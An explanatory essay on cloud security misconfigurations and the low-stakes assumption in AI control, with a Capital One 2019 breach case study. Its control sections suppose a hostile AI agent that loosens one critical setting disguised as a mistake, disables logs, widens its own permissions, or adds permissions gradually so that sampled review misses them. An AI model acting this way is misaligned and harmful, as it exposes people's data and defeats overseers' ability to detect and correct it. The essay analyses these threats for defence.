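# Single security misconfigurations and the low-stakes assumption in AI control

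## Security settings in the cloud and the AI agents that change them

A security misconfiguration is a setting that gives more access, or less protection, than its owner intended, in software that otherwise works as designed. Examples include a store of customer files that anyone on the internet can open, and a remote login that accepts a password alone when the company meant to require a second check. Misconfigurations are very common in cloud computing, where companies rent servers and storage from providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google and control them almost entirely through settings. Investigators have traced some of the largest data breaches to a single wrong setting, including the 2019 theft of about 100 million people's records from the bank Capital One. As far as anyone knows, most wrong settings do no harm.

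People used to write nearly all of these settings. Now AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things like run commands or edit settings, write a growing share. Misconfiguration is an old problem in computer security, so people who study how to keep AI systems from doing damage now need to know how much damage one changed setting can do.

### Misconfigurations, bugs and stolen passwords

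The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *configuration settings* as the parameters of hardware, software or firmware that someone can change and that affect a system's security or functions. It defines a *misconfiguration* as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. Almost every system is suboptimal in some way, so a narrower definition is more useful for judging harm. The definition above is narrower because it depends on what the owner intended. Under it, a hospital that unintentionally puts patient files in a public folder has a misconfiguration, but a museum that intentionally puts its photographs in one does not.

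A software bug is a different kind of fault from a misconfiguration. *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2010), a NIST proposal for rating the severity of bad settings, describes a software flaw as an unintended error in design or coding. For example, if a web form doesn't check what visitors type into it, an attacker might type a string that the program runs as a command. The programmers made that mistake, and everyone who runs the same version has it until the maker issues a patch. A misconfiguration can't be patched, because the program is following its settings. Another company may run the same program safely, so the owner has to notice the wrong setting and change it.

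An attacker with a stolen password can log in as an employee would, without exploiting a bug or a wrong setting, and the system cannot easily distinguish the attacker from the employee. In practice the categories overlap, because a stolen password is far more useful where someone forgot to turn on multi-factor authentication.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly count by the US telecoms company, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Among breaches where the way in was known, excluding those that began with an insider's error or misuse, attackers exploited a vulnerability in 31% and abused credentials in 13%. Miscellaneous errors, a category that includes misconfigurations and other staff mistakes, account for 8% of all breaches. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, so the 8% excludes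 cases such as a folder of patient files that stood open for a year with no proof that a stranger read it.

Wrong security settings are nearly universal in cloud accounts. Help Net Security's *Weak IAM affects up to 98% of cloud environments* (2026) reports that Intruder, a security vendor, found weak access controls and missing logging in 80% to 98% of accounts. A vendor has reason to set a low bar for "weak", and a weak setting does not necessarily lead to a breach. But even if the true share is much lower, weak settings vastly outnumber known breaches. They also last a long time. Verizon found that among outside suppliers with cloud accounts, it took almost eight months for half of the known problems with weak passwords and wrong permissions to go away.

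### A small shop in the cloud

A small online shop might run on a web server, a rented machine that receives customers' requests and sends back pages. A firewall in front of the server filters traffic according to rules. These rules could let anyone reach the part of the server that delivers web pages, but let only the office's network address reach the part where administrators log in. Simple firewalls check only where a connection comes from and where it is going. A web application firewall also inspects the content of each request and passes on the ones that appear harmless.

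The shop keeps its customers' invoices, which include names and home addresses, in a private bucket. A bucket is a named container for files in a cloud storage service, and its settings determine whether it is private or open to the public.

To fetch an old invoice for a customer, the server needs access to the bucket. The shop could write a permanent password into the server's program, but anyone who got a copy of the program would also have the password. Cloud providers offer roles instead. A role is an identity in a cloud account with a list of permissions, which a machine or program can take on. *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, from the documentation for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sets out the steps for a rented server. The owner creates the role, defines which accounts or services may take it on, lists the actions it allows and the resources it allows them on, and attaches it to the server.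 A program on the server can then collect temporary credentials, which work like a short-lived password, and use them to open the bucket.

The program gets these credentials from instance metadata, Amazon's name for an information service that software on the machine can query. In an AWS example much like the shop, a program looks up the credentials under the name of its role and uses them to access a bucket of photographs. The role permits only reading, so the program can show the photographs but cannot alter or delete them. Amazon automatically makes new credentials available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*.

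Temporary credentials are safer than a permanent password because a copied set soon stops working. But whoever holds them has the role's permissions until they expire. AWS warns that some services can expose them, such as proxies, which are programs that make web requests on someone else's behalf. If an outsider can get the shop's server to request the metadata service's address, the server may fetch its own credentials and hand them over. The outsider can then repeat the request for a new set when the first one expires.

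When a role changes, AWS applies the change to every server that uses it. If the shop grows to forty servers that share one role, a single edit changes what all forty can do.

### Least privilege and layered defence

Least privilege is the rule that each person, program or role gets only the permissions its task needs. The shop's role needs only to read files in one bucket, so under this rule it should not be able to delete them or read the bucket where the accountant keeps the payroll.

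The rule is hard to follow. A role that could read every bucket in the account would serve customers just as well on an ordinary day, so nobody complains and the extra permissions stay. A missing permission causes a failure at once, and whoever fixes it may be in a hurry and may grant too much. There are also legitimate reasons for loose settings. Scarfone and Mell give the example of locking an account after failed logins. A limit of one failure protects best against password guessing, but it locks out every employee who mistypes a password. It also lets an attacker lock people out by deliberately entering one wrong password for each account.

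Layered defence means putting several protections between an attacker and the target, so that one failure does not expose everything. To steal the shop's invoices, an attacker has to get past the firewall and gain control of the server or its credentials, and the role must also allow reading the bucket that holds the invoices.

Suppose someone now weakens only one setting. If the firewall lets the whole internet reach the administrators' login, strangers can try to log in, but they still need a key. The shop has lost one layer of protection and probably nothing else. If the role can instead read every bucket, an outsider gains nothing until they break into the server. Then they could take the payroll as well as the invoices.

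If the bucket becomes public, however, the other protections no longer help. A bucket has its own internet address, and requests to that address bypass the shop's firewall, its server and the server's role. Anyone who finds the address can download every invoice.

The danger of an edit depends on what it exposes and on what other protections remain, so the text of the edit alone does not settle it. Making a bucket public can be dangerous, but it is harmless if the bucket holds only product photographs, and the shop may well want it. Opening the administrators' login could ruin the shop if the password there is "password". Scarfone and Mell note the same range among vulnerabilities in general, where one may give an attacker full control of a system while another only lets him read an insignificant file.

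### Agents that write and apply the settings

Many companies now describe their servers and buckets in text files instead of setting them up by clicking through menus, a practice called infrastructure as code. A tool such as Terraform reads the files and builds or alters the servers and buckets to match. A developer who wants a change submits a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can inspect before they merge it into the shared files. In the shop, making the bucket public could take an edit of a line or two.

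Agents now write many of these edits. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected about 350,000 infrastructure pull requests opened on GitHub between January 2025 and May 2026. Agents accounted for fewer than 100 a month before May 2025, but for 8,057 of roughly 35,400, or 23%, in May 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers identified agents by their accounts and by traces in the edits, and counted any agent that left no trace as human.

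Barrak and colleagues estimate that 24% of agent pull requests that added resources to existing infrastructure also broadened permissions. This does not prove carelessness, since a new component often needs new permissions to work. The volume of such edits has certainly grown, but the study did not establish that agents broaden permissions more often than people do.

It is less clear whether anyone reviews the edits before they are merged. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in which an agent had changed both a program and its infrastructure. Depending on the dataset, between 43% and 56% were merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. Such mixed edits made up less than 5% of the agents' pull requests, and agents from mid-2025 are now outdated, so the figures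 may not apply to current practice.

A survey of companies by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks suggests that review is patchy there too. According to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026), nearly three-quarters of organisations let agents modify code, delivery pipelines or production environments (the live systems that customers use), while 37% enforced manual security reviews. DQ Channels' *Palo Alto Networks report highlights sensitive data exposure as top AI risk* gives the first figure as 89% for the same survey of 2,800 people, with a slightly different list of things the agents can change. Both lists combine ordinary code with infrastructure, so neither figure shows how many companies let an agent edit a firewall or a role.

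*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a survey in which roughly three in ten organisations said they would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work.

An agent that manages the shop's settings needs its own role, and least privilege is hard to apply to that role. The agent's task is to edit firewalls, buckets and other roles, and unless someone limits which roles it can edit and how, it can grant itself almost any permission. Companies do not seem to be handling this well. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, described in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), most respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Help Net Security that organisations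 put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, and that they rarely reach that point.

### The question for AI control

AI control is the study and use of measures meant to keep harm low even if the AI system is trying to cause it. Such measures cannot rely on the system's good intentions or on instructions it could ignore.

Most of the known disasters with security settings began with a human mistake, and no AI system was trying to cause them. They are still good evidence for AI control, because a public storage bucket exposes the same data whether an engineer opened it by mistake or a hostile agent did so on purpose. A hostile agent is more dangerous, though, because it could look for the one setting that mattered and leave the rest correct, whereas an engineer's mistakes fall on important and unimportant settings more or less at random.

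Researchers in AI control call a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, and many of their recommendations depend on whether that is true. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to edit its cloud security settings. If each weakened setting does only a little harm, the owner can let the agent work, review some of its edits every Friday and correct what has gone wrong. But if a single edit on Monday can publish every invoice, the Friday review comes too late to prevent a disaster.

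## What "low-stakes" means and what it assumes

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) defined the low-stakes assumption precisely. In a low-stakes situation, he writes, "we care very little about any small number of decisions", and only the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it matters. In a high-stakes situation, one or a few decisions can cause serious and lasting harm.

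Christiano used the low-stakes assumption to narrow the research problem. To train a well-behaved AI system, developers have to choose a good objective, meaning a measure of what counts as good behaviour, and make sure the system also behaves well in situations unlike those it met in training. If the stakes are low, they can mostly stop worrying about unfamiliar situations. The system may handle a new kind of input badly for a while, but they retrain it on the new data, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. Christiano accepted that many AI safety problems involve abrupt and irreversible harm, and he set catastrophes aside as a separate part of the problem.

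Whether the stakes are low depends mostly on where the system works and what it can reach, so a developer has to argue case by case that they are. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) show what such an argument might look like, using the example of a research agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, and then its developers reset the datacentre. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues think this setup is plausibly low-stakes, partly because the agent has so few ways to affect the outside world. An agent that edits a company's live firewalls and storage is not isolated in this way.

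### The formal version

Christiano describes a system that receives inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T], where T is the total number of decisions. For a shop's cloud agent, an input might be a request to let a new server read the invoices, and the output would be the agent's edit to the access settings.

U[t](y) is the expected value of the outcome if the system gives output y at step t and is aligned at every later step. An aligned system acts as its owner intends. The difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) is the value of choosing y over y′ at step t.

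The maximum harm of one decision, ρ (rho), is the largest such difference any single decision can make. The correction delay, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before feedback on an earlier one can change its behaviour. If an agent makes 50 edits a week and its developers retrain it every Friday, k is about 50.

The goal is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve. The O means "up to a constant factor", so the formula describes how fast the shortfall may grow, not its exact size.

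To argue that this goal is reachable, Christiano splits the shortfall into one loss per decision. Suppose an aligned agent would leave the shop with $100,000 after three edits. The actual agent's first edit loses $300, so the shop would end with $99,700 if all went well from then on. The second edit loses nothing and the third loses $500, which leaves $99,200. The shortfall of $800 is the sum of the three losses. In general, the shortfall is the sum over all t of U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]), where y*[t] is the aligned system's output. No term can be larger than ρ.

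A system that never learned could lose ρ every time, for a total of ρT. Online learning, the theory of systems that learn while they act, has methods whose total losses grow only with √T. The proofs require a convex loss function, roughly one shaped like a bowl, so that steps downhill lead to the lowest point. Neural networks do not have convex loss functions, and Christiano concedes that he cannot easily prove the bound for them. He still expects something similar to hold, as long as training can find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one.

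The argument also assumes a perfect objective, one that scores every decision at its true value. This assumption is hard to meet for security settings. A public storage bucket does no visible harm until a stranger finds it, so an edit that made one public may appear in the training data as a success.

### Why ρ has to be a maximum

If an agent makes 10,000 changes that can each cost at most $1,000, and k is 50, then ρk is $50,000, the most the agent can lose before its developers can correct it. As Christiano points out, this bound is useful only if ρk is small relative to the total value at stake. A $50,000 loss is small for a bank but may be most of a small shop's annual profit, so the same changes can be low-stakes for the bank and high-stakes for the shop.

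Even in the bank's case, the guarantee starts out weak. After 10,000 changes, ρk√T is $5 million if the constant is ignored, which is half the $10 million that an agent would lose by doing as badly as possible every time. After a million changes, it is $50 million out of a possible $1 billion, or 5%. The guarantee improves the longer the agent works because the possible shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

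Now suppose that one of the 10,000 changes could cost $270 million, about what Capital One paid in a fine and a customer settlement after its 2019 breach. The other 9,999 would cost no more than before, but ρ for the whole stream is now $270 million, which makes ρk $13.5 billion. All the changes together could cost only about $280 million, so the bound no longer rules out any possible loss.

The average possible cost of a change is only about $28,000. An owner who used that average in place of ρ would put the possible loss before correction at $1.4 million, when a single change could cost more than 190 times that. The average is a fair guide to the cost of one honest mistake on a random change, but not to the loss an agent could cause by picking its target. The owner could set the expensive change aside and apply the formula to the other 9,999, but only if someone could identify it beforehand.

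Better mathematics can reduce the effect of the delay, but not the effect of a single expensive change. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and Zhang, 2025) reviews methods for learning when feedback arrives late. For convex losses and a fixed delay of d rounds, earlier researchers had already achieved a shortfall that grows with √(dT), which is smaller than k√T for the same delay. In the example with the $1,000 limit, this would cut the figure from $5 million to about $700,000, again leaving out constants. But the paper's analysis makes the standard assumption that the gradient, or steepness, of the loss is capped in every round. One round with a very steep loss raises the cap for every round, just as one expensive change raises ρ.

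*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) objects more generally that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. The usual goal is for the average loss per step to shrink towards zero, but a system can achieve this while making arbitrarily harmful mistakes. The paper proposes judging a system by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A system with a 99.99% chance at each of 10,000 steps looks nearly perfect on average, but it has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

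Plaut and colleagues then ask when a system could learn safely despite such risks. Trial and error alone can't make this safe, because any untried action might be the disastrous one, so they let the system ask a mentor for help. They also assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Security edits can meet this assumption only if "similar" accounts for what an edit exposes, since two nearly identical edits may open very different storage buckets.

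### Harm that someone can still undo

Christiano's definition of U assumes good decisions from the next step on, so harm that a later decision can still undo hardly counts towards ρ.

Suppose an agent gives the public access to the bucket that holds the shop's invoices. A theft of the invoices would cost $2 million, and a stranger has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the bucket between one edit and the next. If the next edit closes the bucket, the expected cost of opening it was $2,000. Each later edit that leaves it open accounts for roughly another $2,000 of expected loss. After 50 edits the expected loss is close to $100,000, but the formula spreads it over 50 decisions. Under this definition, opening the bucket may be a fairly low-stakes decision even though the theft would be a disaster.

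The result depends heavily on the one-in-1,000 estimate. If strangers scan for open buckets all day and usually find one within minutes, the chance is close to one, and the decision to open the bucket has an expected cost of nearly $2 million. The calculation also assumes that a well-behaved agent would come back and close the bucket, but closing it can't undo a download, and an agent that has moved on to the mail server may make excellent decisions there without ever looking at the bucket again.

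An edit that interferes with correction itself is a harder case. If an agent turns off the logs, this may barely affect ρ, since an aligned agent would turn them back on at the next step. But a real agent may leave them off, depriving its developers of the data they need to retrain it, so k has no clear limit. Christiano addresses this with a separate condition that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from humans. An agent that can edit logging and its own role's permissions may not meet this condition.

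### How a low-stakes world can still go badly

Christiano notes that a low-stakes world can still be unsafe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days, so no single decision matters much. AI could still cause huge trouble there if people did not understand what it was doing, because things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

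A company's agent might add one permission to one role every day, each time with a plausible reason. After a year, every server could read every bucket. Retraining won't prevent this if reviewers approve each edit, since the agent learns from their approval.

Buhl and colleagues allow for errors that remain after training. They suggest a bound of O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is a limit on the share of cases the system still gets wrong after successful training. The added term grows in direct proportion to T, so its average per change does not fall over a longer deployment. If ε′ is 1%, the earlier figures of 10,000 changes at up to $1,000 each make this term $100,000. If ρ is instead $270 million, the term is $27 billion, which again is far more than the owner could lose, so the bound is of no use to the owner.

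Small steps can also raise ρ. If each server can read only its own bucket, a firewall mistake that lets an attacker into one server exposes one bucket. Once a year of added permissions has let that server read every bucket, the same mistake exposes all of them. A stream of changes can therefore start out low-stakes and become high-stakes even though a reviewer would have approved each edit.

### Diffuse and concentrated threats

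Researchers in AI control make a related distinction between diffuse and concentrated threats. A diffuse threat is harm that requires many bad actions, each of which is weak evidence of bad intent, while a concentrated threat requires only a few, each of which is strong evidence.

Both definitions combine how many actions the harm requires with how incriminating each action looks. The two often go together but don't have to. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* separates concentrated from non-concentrated failures by the number of actions alone.

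Buhl and colleagues write Z for the smallest number of bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, independently of each other, and takes 50 actions before anyone can correct it. If Z is five, the chance of at least five errors is about one in 7,000. If Z is one, the chance of an unacceptable outcome is about 40%, under their pessimistic assumption that every error is as harmful as possible. They say their argument fails in high-stakes contexts.

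Whether a model is guilty is a separate question from how much harm it does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the catastrophic risks from the AI company's own models, defines sabotage broadly enough to include inadvertent harm. A model might tamper with an organisation's work because it has dangerous goals, or it might make "more innocent mistakes" in a situation where the stakes are particularly high, and the harm could be the same in both cases.

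Crossing the number of actions with their appearance gives four cases.

| | Each action could be an honest mistake | Each action is strong evidence of bad intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Many actions needed** | Diffuse threat: an agent does slightly careless work on hundreds of security edits | An agent tries thousands of passwords on an administrator's account |
| **One or a few actions enough** | An agent leaves one security setting too loose, and it is the setting that protects the customer records | Concentrated threat: an agent turns off the monitoring and sends the customer records to an outside server |

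Password guessing is the easiest case for a defender because it involves many attempts, and any one of them exposes the agent if noticed. A loose security setting is the hardest case because it can cause a disaster by itself, so the defender cannot wait for a pattern to emerge, and it looks like a mistake that engineers make every week.

A malicious misconfiguration looks innocent because loose settings are so common. Barrak and colleagues' estimate that 24% of agents' additions to existing infrastructure also broadened permissions gives a rough idea of how common. If about a quarter of 10,000 changes broaden permissions for ordinary reasons, and one more does so out of malice, a reviewer who picks a permission-broadening change at random has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of picking the malicious one. The reviewer would be right to presume innocence nearly every time. But the reviewer does not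 need to know the intent to stop the harm, only to see that the setting is dangerous.

### Reviewing changes after the event

Suppose the owner reviews a random 2% of changes some time after they take effect. If the agent makes 500 bad changes, the owner will review ten of them on average, and the chance of reviewing at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰, which is above 99.99%. If the agent makes a single bad change, the owner will miss it 98% of the time. Even if the owner reviewed half of all changes, which would take 25 times as much reviewing, they would still miss it half the time.

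Reviewing a small sample of changes works well when harm builds up slowly. On average, the first bad change the reviewer sees is the fiftieth. If each one costs the owner at most $1,000, the owner has lost at most $50,000 by then and can still prevent the other 450.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a bad change on sight, which is doubtful when each one looks like an honest mistake. If the reviewer recognises only one in ten, the chance of catching at least one of the 500 falls to about 63%, and the chance of catching a lone bad change falls to 0.2%. A reviewer could also look at several of the 500, put each down to carelessness and fix them one by one without suspecting the agent. That would repair some of the settings, but the agent would carry on.

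The review also comes after the change has taken effect, so even a reviewer who reads every change and makes no mistakes may be too late to prevent the harm. The owner may learn what happened and prevent a repeat, which helps a lot if the harm takes 500 changes but very little if one was enough.

Some changes that may be enough to cause a disaster on their own still leave time to fix them. A comment under Redwood Research's post gives the example of catastrophically insecure code that rarely runs, which its owner might have weeks to find. Similarly, closing a public bucket before any stranger notices it prevents the whole loss. But the reviewer has to open that particular change to find the problem, and a 2% sample will usually leave it out.

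## Capital One, 2019: a firewall setting and the records of 100 million people

On 22 and 23 March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied the credit card applications of about 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians from storage buckets that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. She reached the buckets through a misconfigured web application firewall. The bank learned of the breach in July, when a stranger emailed it.

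The breach has an unusually full public record because Thompson stood trial and a regulator penalised the bank. The record is detailed enough to examine how much of the harm came from the firewall setting and how much from the bank's other weaknesses. It also covers many other AWS customers with the same kind of misconfiguration, most of whom seem to have lost no data.

### The theft and its discovery

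The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Thompson* (2025), a ruling on the appeal of Thompson's sentence, outlines her method. She had worked on Amazon's storage service, and more than two years after leaving she began scanning millions of AWS addresses for vulnerable systems. When she found one, she obtained security credentials from it and saved them on her computer. If the credentials allowed it, she then downloaded the customer's data.

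The FBI's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), a sworn statement by the agent who led the investigation, gives the dates for Capital One. The bank found in its logs an attempt to reach its data on 12 March from an address belonging to a company that sells anonymous internet connections. On 22 March someone used the firewall's role to list the bank's buckets several times and then copy data from some of them. On 21 April someone listed the buckets again. A file with that date on the code-sharing site GitHub contained the three commands used in the theft and the names of more than 700 buckets. The file's web address included Thompson's full name.

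In private Twitter messages in June, Thompson told Kat Valentine, a security professional, about the theft, sent links to the data and threatened to distribute it. Valentine reported this to the bank. The email Capital One received on 17 July came from someone the bank did not know, who wrote that some of its data seemed to have leaked onto GitHub. The bank confirmed the theft two days later, and FBI agents arrested Thompson before the end of the month.

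The copying began 117 days before 17 July, so the correction delay k covered at least every security decision the bank made in that time.

The firewall may have been misconfigured long before the theft, which was discovered four months after it happened. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) counts those four months from the initial misconfiguration instead of the theft, but the court records do not give the date of the misconfiguration. People rarely complain about excess access, so the wrong setting could have been in place for years.

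Most of the stolen data consisted of names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories. The FBI's first count also included about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. *The Capital One Breach* (Daswani and Elbayadi, 2021) gives later counts of 140,000 and 80,000. *Lessons learned* (Poston, 2019) also lists a million Canadian Social Insurance numbers.

### What the breach cost

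In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of US national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC (2020) gave the bank some credit for how it had notified and helped its customers. Iain Thomson reported in *The Register* that the bank later paid $190 million after customer lawsuits, a little under $2 for each American whose data Thompson took. The fine and the payment total $270 million.

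This excludes the bank's own spending on the investigation and repairs, and the damage to its reputation. The bank's shares fell 5.9% after the announcement and 15% over the following two weeks, although share price is a poor measure of lasting loss.

A jury convicted Thompson in 2022 of wire fraud and computer crimes. Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already spent in custody and five years of probation. He also ordered her to pay $40.7 million in restitution, which does not add to the bank's costs. The Ninth Circuit threw out the sentence as too lenient in March 2025, but in October 2025 Lasnik imposed much the same sentence and left the restitution order in place, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*.

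A professional criminal with the same access might have harmed the customers much more than Thompson did. The Ninth Circuit found that she had looked into ways to profit from the data but had not sold or distributed any of it. Dark Reading's *Capital One* reported at the time that the bank thought it unlikely that anyone had used the data for fraud. So the theft cost $270 million even though, as far as anyone knows, Thompson never used the records against the people in them.

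### How the firewall gave away its own credentials

Security researchers call the technique server-side request forgery. An attacker sends a server a request that makes the server send a second request on the attacker's behalf. The second request comes from inside the network, so it can reach addresses closed to outsiders. For example, a website might let users add a picture by typing its web address. If the site fetches whatever address it gets, a user can type the address of an internal page and read what comes back.

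This weakness is a particular problem in a web application firewall, which receives requests from strangers and passes on the harmless ones. Capital One's firewall was ModSecurity, a free program that runs alongside a web server. The misconfiguration let an outsider make it relay a request to the metadata service, which hands out a role's temporary credentials. The metadata service handled the request like any other from that machine and returned the credentials of the firewall's role, which the firewall passed back to Thompson.

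AWS introduced these temporary credentials in 2012 as a safer replacement for permanent keys, according to Skyhigh Security's *How an Attacker Could Use Instance Metadata to Breach AWS*. They expired after about six hours by default, according to the security firm Securosis, but that is plenty of time to copy files.

The FBI said in its complaint that a firewall misconfiguration let commands reach a server and run there, and that the first command obtained a role's credentials. It did not mention request forgery or the metadata service. Outside analysts worked out those details within days. One of them, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, simulated the attack in a test account to check them.

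Once Thompson had the credentials, she no longer needed the firewall. She could send commands from her own computer, through services that hid her location, and AWS would treat them as coming from the role. She listed the buckets and copied the data that the role had permission to read.

The role could read far more than a firewall seems to need. Capital One told the FBI that the role did not normally list buckets. The FBI also traced one of the stolen files and found that the role had opened it only once between 1 January and 20 July 2019, on the day of the theft. The firewall had worked for more than six months without using that file, though it had permission to read it throughout. One file is not enough to establish how much of the role's access was unnecessary. Poston's claim that the firewall could read every stored file goes further than the FBI's evidence. The complaint describes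 a list of more than 700 buckets and copying from some of them.

The bank encrypted its files as standard, but this did not protect the data. It said in its announcement that the access "also enabled the decrypting of data". Cloud providers usually keep the keys in a separate service, and a role with permission to use a key can have files decrypted when it reads them. Encryption of this kind protects against a thief who steals a disk, or whose credentials lack that permission. *HSM and TPM Failures in Cloud* (2025), a study of failures in hardware that guards encryption keys, uses Capital One as an example of how badly set access permissions can make even strong encryption irrelevant.

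Another protection seems to have held. The bank had replaced many Social Security numbers with tokens, stand-in values that are useless without a separate system to translate them. Thompson got about 140,000 real numbers, or roughly one for every 700 Americans affected. If the bank had stored all the numbers the way it stored names and addresses, the same firewall setting would have exposed tens of millions.

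### Taking away one condition at a time

In a statement published by Krebs on Security (2019), a security news site, Amazon attributed the intrusion to "a misconfiguration of a web application firewall and not the underlying infrastructure". Amazon had an obvious interest in this explanation because it owned the infrastructure. One way to test the explanation is to change one condition at a time and ask what Thompson could still have done.

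With a correct firewall setting, her scan would have passed over Capital One, and the bank would have lost no data on 22 March. But the role would still have had permission to read the buckets, so any other flaw that let an outsider send requests through that server could have led to the same loss later.

If the metadata service had instead required more than a simple request, as a later version does, the firewall would still have relayed Thompson's message but probably would not have received the credentials. She could then have sent requests into part of the bank's network, but without credentials for its storage. Changing the metadata service was mostly up to Amazon. Fortune's *After Capital One Equifax Marriott and the Rest Just Assume Your Data* (2019) reported that Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, criticised cloud providers for not doing more.

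A narrower role would also have stopped the theft. If the role had allowed only what a firewall needs, such as writing its own logs, Thompson's credentials would have been valid but given her access to nothing valuable. Smaller restrictions might have helped too. Without permission to list the buckets, she would have had to guess their names. If the role couldn't use the encryption keys, she could still have downloaded the files but not read them.

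It is harder to say what a working alarm would have achieved. The bank had the logs, and would have had ten days' notice if anyone had recognised an attempt on 12 March. On 22 March the role listed the buckets, which it did not normally do, and an automatic rule might have cut it off then. An alarm that needed a person to respond would probably have been too slow. Thompson took nearly 30 gigabytes, which a connection of 100 megabits per second can carry in about 40 minutes. An engineer who read the alert the next morning could have shortened the 117 days but not saved most of the data.

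The contents of the buckets also mattered. If the role had been able to read only product photographs, the same breach would have received little public attention.

Amazon was right that a correct firewall setting would have prevented this theft, but a narrower role would also have prevented it, and a stricter metadata service probably would have too. The firewall error was necessary for the harm but not sufficient. Of the two corrections the bank could have made, narrowing the role would have done more than fixing the firewall, which blocks only one way of getting the credentials. A narrower role limits what anyone can take with the credentials, however they get them.

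### Weaknesses that went back to 2015

In its *Consent Order* (2020), the legal document behind the $80 million fine, the regulator, the OCC, found failures well beyond the firewall. In or around 2015, the bank failed to set up effective risk assessment before moving its systems to the cloud. After the move, the OCC also found, the bank lacked some network security controls, adequate tools to prevent data loss, and an effective way of dealing with alerts. Its internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and when they did raise concerns, the board in some cases failed to hold managers to account.

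The bank neither admitted nor denied any of this, and the order never mentions the 2019 theft, so it is not a finding about what caused the breach. But the failures it describes overlap considerably with the breach. A misconfigured firewall is a failure of network security, and data-loss prevention tools might have detected 30 gigabytes leaving. The order does not mention the role's permissions.

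In a case study that AWS published in 2018, a Capital One executive said that the bank had built a risk framework, with the same high standards as for its own data centres, before moving any of its systems to the cloud. It may well have written such a framework, but the OCC complained that the bank's risk assessment did not work.

Novaes Neto, Madnick and colleagues at MIT and the Brazilian bank C6 used public documents to study why Capital One's compliance rules had not prevented the theft (*A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, 2020). They divided the attack into seven steps, from hiding the attacker's location to copying the data, and compared each step with a NIST list of recommended security practices.

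Novaes Neto and colleagues found 61 places where a security practice could have helped, counting a practice once for each step of the attack it applied to. Monitoring for unauthorised people, connections and software applied to all seven steps, and limiting each system to its essential functions applied to six. They judged that the bank had controlled who received credentials but had neglected least privilege, which gave Thompson the access she needed. They concluded that the breach would probably not have happened if the bank had carried out some of these practices properly and consistently.

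That conclusion is plausible but less informative than it appears. The researchers started from a successful attack and looked for recommendations that might have stopped it, and a long enough list will always contain some. They had no access to the bank's systems, and they did not compare Capital One with banks that had the same gaps but suffered no breach. Their count shows how many chances there were to stop Thompson, but not how unusual Capital One was in missing them.

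Novaes Neto and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that employees had also raised concerns about high turnover in the cybersecurity unit. According to that report, the bank bought software to detect hacking around late 2017 and had not finished installing it more than a year later.

Ross Young, who worked at Capital One at the time, says in Control D's podcast *Inside the Capital One Breach* that there was another gap. He says the data left through a new AWS region (a group of data centres) where the bank had not yet set up its tools against data loss. The court records do not confirm this. If he is right, it would help explain why nobody noticed the copying and would fit the OCC's finding about data loss.

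### Whether one setting can be the cause

Many security specialists object to the claim that a single error caused a breach. Doppler's *Understanding cybersecurity at multiple levels* (2025) describes the Capital One breach as a cascade of failures across several layers. Doppler sells security software and benefits if companies think they need more layers, but the objection is much older than the company.

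The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in complex systems such as nuclear plants, distinguished between active and latent failures. An active failure is a mistake or violation by someone in direct contact with the system, such as an operator who closes the wrong valve, and its effects appear almost immediately. A latent failure is a weakness that designers or managers created earlier, and it can go unnoticed for years until other failures combine with it. Reason thought that accident investigators tend to blame the operator because the operator's mistake is the easiest to see, even though the other failures that led to the accident were often already there.

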